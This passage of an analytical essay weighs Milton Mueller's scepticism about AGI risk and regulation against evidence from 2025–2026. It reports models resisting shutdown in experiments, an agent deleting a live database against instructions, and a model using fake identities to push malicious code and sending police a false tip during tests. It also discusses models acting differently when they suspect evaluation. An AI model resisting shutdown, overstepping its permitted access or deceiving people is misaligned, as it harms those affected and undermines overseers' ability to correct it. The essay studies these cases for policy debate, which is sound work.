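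Mueller is largely right about motive. Palisade did find more resistance when it warned models that they would never run again, but it thought the models had probably recognized the warning as fiction. However, conflicting instructions do not fully explain codex-mini's 47%, because the instruction in that case specified which task took priority. Anyone who relies on an off switch will want it to work even when the prompt is badly worded.

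### Tests, internal use and public products

Mueller also argued in December 2025 that no such behavior had appeared in systems that customers use. A commentator for O'Reilly, a technology publisher, likewise knew of no case outside research in which a model had threatened blackmail. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research.

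Driverless cars are Mueller's example of autonomous machines already in use. They control their own braking and steering, but a passenger sets the destination, and no car has acted to prevent itself from being parked. Their mistakes are also visible. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and the company recalled its fleet to change the software. The suspension and recall are the feedback Mueller describes, though they came after a serious injury, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

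Ordinary alignment gaps have occurred in software products. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. This happened before Mueller published his claim, and it contradicts the claim if he meant every harmful departure from instructions, but not if he meant only resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of independent goals.

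The most serious incidents of 2026 happened in tests. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. It asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, models acted against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

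AISI found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar conduct outside tests. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the exercise as having no legitimate solution. But the model sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed for a legitimate solution, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

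Anthropic's own tests did cause harm. In September it assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during hacking exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, then used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. It also calculated that the hacking safeguards on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents.

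Internal use lies between a test and a public product, because employees give a model real work before or alongside its release. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents from both tests and internal use. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the conduct much less serious than the break-ins.

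Mueller's claim about independent goals in public products therefore still holds on this evidence. It is less reassuring than it was in 2025, because these tests affected real people and a company that uses a model for its own work is already relying on it.

### How long did it take to notice?

AISI's case went fairly well. The misconduct began on July 25, general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. But AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on alert people, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable model.

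Anthropic took much longer to notice its incidents. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress noted that the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic first disclosed happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of records.

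A smaller case shows the same weakness. On July 18, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the company didn't inform them until October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, adds that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip and that it didn't seem to have diverted police resources. A more capable system could do a lot of harm if it went unnoticed for that long.

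Companies did respond once they knew about such incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. The company also added monitoring and new tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time.

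This is progress by feedback, but repairing a language model is harder than the word "reprogram" suggests, because nobody can find the faulty line and delete it. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the bad reasoning and found no single cause, although extra alignment training seemed to help. It had not found signs of misconduct this severe in its checks before release.

### Models that suspect a test

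Feedback from tests is useful only if a model behaves in use as it does when tested. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply with shutdown in Google's experiment, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When researchers told it to allow shutdown, it failed less often, but 89% of the remaining failures included this reasoning. If a model treats a shutdown message as a puzzle, its response is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real one, which is a fair reason to doubt alarming results.

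Reassuring results can be doubted for the same reason. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In Anthropic's simulated version, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do in a real setting.

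A model's stated belief is not much help either. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. By September, the company regretted relying so heavily on what the models had written. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

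Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, got a similar result at AISI. In simulated versions of the incident, the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar problems in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to treat this behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

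Restaurant inspectors have the same difficulty when kitchen staff know they are coming, and they solve it with surprise visits. The nearest equivalent for AI is monitoring models during real work. This would be consistent with Mueller's view that institutions can learn from mistakes, but it requires companies to look for behavior that may not show up in any test.

### Does a dangerous machine need desires?

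Mueller ties both goals and general intelligence to being alive, so he sees no reason for a machine to turn against people. That is a good objection to anyone who treats Palisade's results as evidence that AI systems fear death. It doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot needs no feelings, just as a heat-seeking missile can follow an aircraft without feeling any desire to. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise use "want" for behavior that steers toward an outcome, whether or not the machine feels anything.

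Behavior that looks like a survival instinct can come from something other than desire. Anthropic traced Claude's threats of blackmail in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A threat learned from such text can still do as much damage as a sincere one. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits, so a machine without feelings can still be misaligned.

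The incidents of 2026 show that a machine with no goal of its own can do harm while pursuing an assigned task. They do not show a will to survive or a goal that lasts beyond the task. In Google's experiment, every model allowed shutdown once it had finished the problems, which suggests that a limited task gives a machine only a limited reason to resist. Humans would probably lose control permanently only to a machine whose objective has no natural end, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A company could supply such an objective, without any accident in training, by telling an agent to keep a business growing.

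## The policy case: how extinction fears are said to distort regulation, and who gains

If a company tells an AI agent to keep a business growing and the agent does harm, Mueller would blame the company. He thinks fear of AGI draws attention away from the people who give such instructions. He also thinks this fear leads regulators to treat AI as a single dangerous thing and then seek control over all of it.

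### The people behind the machine

Weather control is one of Mueller's examples. Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of the weather and the system floods a valley. People would have had to build the equipment, connect the system to it, choose what weather to aim for and decide that nobody needed to approve each storm. Saying that "AI" caused the flood leaves out those decisions.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, makes a similar complaint about company executives. He writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic describe an existential threat as if they were "passive witnesses" and someone else should prevent it, although their own companies are building the systems they warn about.

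This argument supports rules for developers at least as well as it supports Mueller's preference for rules about uses. Nobody told Mythos 5 to invent false identities during the British hacking exercise, so responsibility falls on those who trained it and those who ran the test. To hold them responsible, a court or regulator would need a standard of care, which is already a rule about models if it specifies, for example, the checks a developer must make before connecting one to the internet.

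The threat of being sued afterwards also gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage, for example, could pay for at most 1% of it.

### Rules for uses

Mueller wants the institutions that already oversee particular uses of AI to make the rules for those uses, an approach called application-level regulation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration would judge software that reads X-rays, the highway safety regulator would deal with driverless cars, and the courts would decide whether training on a novel infringes its copyright. A wrong diagnosis has little in common with a car braking too late, even if similar software caused both, and different agencies already employ the people who understand each problem.

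In August 2026, Mueller appeared on a podcast with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. According to the institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026), the participants asked whether existing laws and liability could deal with harms from AI without giving governments broad authority over which models companies may release.

Mueller accepts that some of the dangers of AI are very large, including rivalry between states, autonomous weapons, and chemical or biological terrorism. In all of these, people use AI against other people, so he can take them seriously without believing in an AGI with aims of its own.

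However, they are difficult to regulate at the application level. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, but terrorists don't seek regulatory approval, and civilian agencies don't supervise military weapons. AI safety researchers can add that the AI developer may be the only party able to refuse a request for help with a pathogen, because the request reaches its model before anyone has bought or built anything.

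A model can also do harm before it has any application. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the cyberattacks of summer 2026, which hit the AI company Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States, came from models that companies were still developing and testing. Sector regulators had no product to examine. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want legal safeguards for the development process itself. Mueller could answer that the law already covers a company whose software breaks into somebody else's network, but that law mostly takes effect after the break-in.

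Rules for AI models can coexist with rules for their uses. The European Union's AI Act has requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and separate ones for the most capable models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that Article 55 requires providers of those models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The institute considers this duty valuable but its scope legally uncertain, because so much depends on one definition. That uncertainty suggests that model-level rules can be as hard to draft as Mueller expects.

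Experience with the internet does not settle the matter in Mueller's favor either. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and proposed exploring a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, has doubts about the institution for reasons Mueller would recognize. On the internet, one organization develops technical standards, regional registries coordinate network addresses, and nobody has authority over the whole. Yet Komaitis calls the testing essential, because governments otherwise depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies.

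### Licenses and computing power

Mueller objects most to controls that apply before anyone has used a system. If developers needed a license to release a frontier model, a government could decide which programs the public may use. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller warns that restrictions across the digital ecosystem harm free expression, competition and the freedom to experiment. He thinks some proposals would also require "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could backfire on the people who made them.

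Mueller doubts that controls on computing power would stay limited, even though they seem to be a narrower tool because frontier models need specialized chips that only a few companies can make. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, a late-2026 essay on US limits on chip exports, he argues that such controls cannot work without taking in more and more of the digital economy. He adds that they help China's government, which launched a $47 billion chip fund in 2024, do what it already wants. It discourages Chinese companies from buying chips from Nvidia, the leading American supplier, while US controls cut willing customers off from the best foreign chips.

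EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The appeal of such a high threshold is that it affects almost no computer users. One Nvidia H100 chip, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need more than 300 years to reach it, and a thousand running perfectly would need about four months.

But if better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after five years it would take a thirty-second as much, and about 31 chips could do the computation in the same four months. Regulators would then have to let the ability spread or lower the threshold until it covered many ordinary businesses. Mueller's prediction of ever-wider controls is plausible if regulators keep lowering the threshold. They could instead use it to gain a few years to prepare, and accept that it would not last.

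### The reply to Anthropic's pause proposal

A global pause would be the most sweeping control. In its June report, Anthropic wanted the world to have that option so that institutions and alignment research could keep up. The Internet Governance Project responded by reprinting a passage from Mueller's article in *Telecommunications Policy*.

Mueller argues that a pause would work only if every government and every firm in the computer industry complied. He thinks the United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India are unlikely to trust one another enough, and would not want foreigners to inspect their most advanced software and hardware. Each would have "a strong incentive to defect." Even if inspectors could detect cheating reliably, nobody could force a large state to stop. An effective pause would also require worldwide surveillance of computing.

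Anthropic recognized much of this problem and promised research into the systems that a credible pause would need. The Internet Governance Project thought this research might help but would not remove the main obstacle. It had tried to promote a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and concluded that knowing what to build is easier than getting rival states to commit to it, especially if they must share data.

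The Internet Governance Project also worried about how the U.S. government would use such warnings. Two days before Anthropic published its report, the Trump administration had directed agencies by executive order to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers could then give the government confidential access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Although the program was voluntary and the administration had cut the review period from 90 days, the project objected to letting security agencies review information technology before its release. It saw the militarization of AI as the real risk, and thought that Anthropic's account of the dangers encouraged officials to treat AI as a weapon against China.

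Mueller cites encryption as a precedent. The US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong versions away from civilians, partly to protect its own ability to spy. Mueller says that businesses and civil society forced the government to back down in the 1990s, and that the public internet is more secure as a result.

The comparison works well for models with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), since people can copy these almost as easily as encryption software. It works less well for training a frontier model, which takes a large and visible data center. Encryption is also mainly defensive, while a program that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. The history is good evidence that security agencies can misjudge a civilian technology and keep controls for too long, but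 it doesn't show that every control on a dangerous capability is a mistake.

### A pause between two states

A simple game shows what the argument about defection depends on. Two states each choose to pause or continue, and each prefers a higher score. In one version, continuing carries no danger. In the other, each state believes that if either continues, the risk of catastrophe lowers both scores by 2 points.

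| Choices | No danger | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each |
| One continues, one pauses | 4 for the state that continues, 1 for the other | 2 for the state that continues, −1 for the other |
| Both continue | 2 each | 0 each |

In Mueller's picture, which leaves out the danger of extinction, a state always does better by continuing AI development than by pausing. If its rival pauses, it gets 4 points by continuing and 3 by pausing. If its rival continues, it gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. Both states therefore continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from a mutual pause. Inspections alone would not help, because a state that saw its rival pausing would still want to continue. Preventing this would require a penalty of more than 1 point for cheating, and Mueller doubts that anyone could impose it on a great power.

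With the shared danger, a state whose rival pauses gets 3 by pausing and only 2 by continuing, so neither has a reason to break a mutual pause. But a state that pauses alone gets −1, so each needs to trust the other to pause. If *p* is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, and continuing is worth 2*p*. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is above one half. If the danger means a loss of *L* points, a state should pause when *p* × *L* is greater than 1. A state that put the loss at 10 would need only a little more than a 10% chance that its rival would pause. Here inspections help a great deal even without punishment, because they can give each side confidence that the other will pause.

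Mueller's argument therefore depends on the assumption that governments value a lead more than they fear the danger. That may well be true of the great powers today, and trust is harder to achieve among more states. If five other powers were each independently 90% likely to comply, the chance that all five would comply would be only 59%. But a serious accident could change a government's view of the danger, and with it the incentive to defect.

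This argument is in some tension with Mueller's own account of AI competition. He argues in the chip essay that AI is not a race and has no finish line. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) takes the same view, citing political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that national power depends much more on using new technologies across an economy than on inventing them first. If that is right, a short lead is worth little, so a state would gain little by cheating on a pause. Mueller can reply that states act on what they believe, and he does call the advantages of leadership "alleged." In that case, persuading governments that there is no race would make a pause easier to agree on, even though Mueller sees no need for one.

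### Had the "doomers" retreated?

The July letter from AI company employees had already weakened the Internet Governance Project's claim that most doomers had retreated from fears of extinction to fears of unemployment. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signers, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, wanted the US government to have tools for slowing AI if necessary.

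In September, the heads of the AI companies joined in. Amodei argued in a September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace (Foster, 2026, *AI leaders call for a slowdown*). Palfrey wrote that the leaders of three of the biggest AI companies seemed to agree that day on moderating the pace (2026, *Holding up more voices in this big week*). On September 23, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

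That is a warning of existential risk, so the fear had not shrunk to unemployment. The Internet Governance Project has a partial defense, since these executives warned of something that could happen without predicting that it would. It had noted in June that Amodei explicitly rejects doomerism. But this defense creates a problem for Mueller, because if most people who want a slowdown don't expect extinction, refuting those who do leaves most of the case for a slowdown unanswered.

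### Who gains

Mueller mostly names the state as the beneficiary. He argues that centralized control over computing would strengthen governments, and in the United States especially the national security agencies, at the expense of individual rights and companies with new products. He mentions Elon Musk's financial interest only in a footnote.

Mueller makes his clearest claim about companies in his essay on Nvidia, where he writes of obvious links between chip export controls and lobbying by "a few big American companies" that want protection from foreign competitors. He calls this "corporate rent-seeking," the pursuit of profit through political favors. The editors' introduction to the essay includes frontier AI laboratories among those seeking protection, but the passage about lobbying does not. Mueller also connects the controls to extinction fears. In his view, people came to believe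 that a superintelligence would threaten humanity, concluded that the United States had to win the race to build it, and then supported export controls to keep China behind.

That is a narrower charge than claiming that AI companies invented the fear of extinction to help themselves. Businesses are also divided on export controls, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against them for years. And the controls could benefit the companies that lobbied for them while still reducing a real danger.

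Other critics of AGI talk focus on the companies. Barrett calls the executives' warnings misdirection. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the promise of AGI helps the largest companies attract money and deflect scrutiny. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and paradise both exaggerate what the software can do and distract from harms such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

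Some evidence suggests that the companies' calls for regulation have placed few burdens on them so far. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. Palfrey welcomed the September statements but described them as "just words from corporate actors" with a record of charging ahead.

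AI Now, Bender and Hanna share much of Mueller's skepticism about AGI but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about policy. They want stronger regulation of AI companies, including limits on the data they collect and more protection for workers. AI Now would also require companies to show that their products are safe before selling them. Mueller fears state power more than they do and trusts competition more. Those beliefs come from his work on telephone monopolies and the internet, and they explain much better than his rejection of AGI why he wants less regulation of AI as such.
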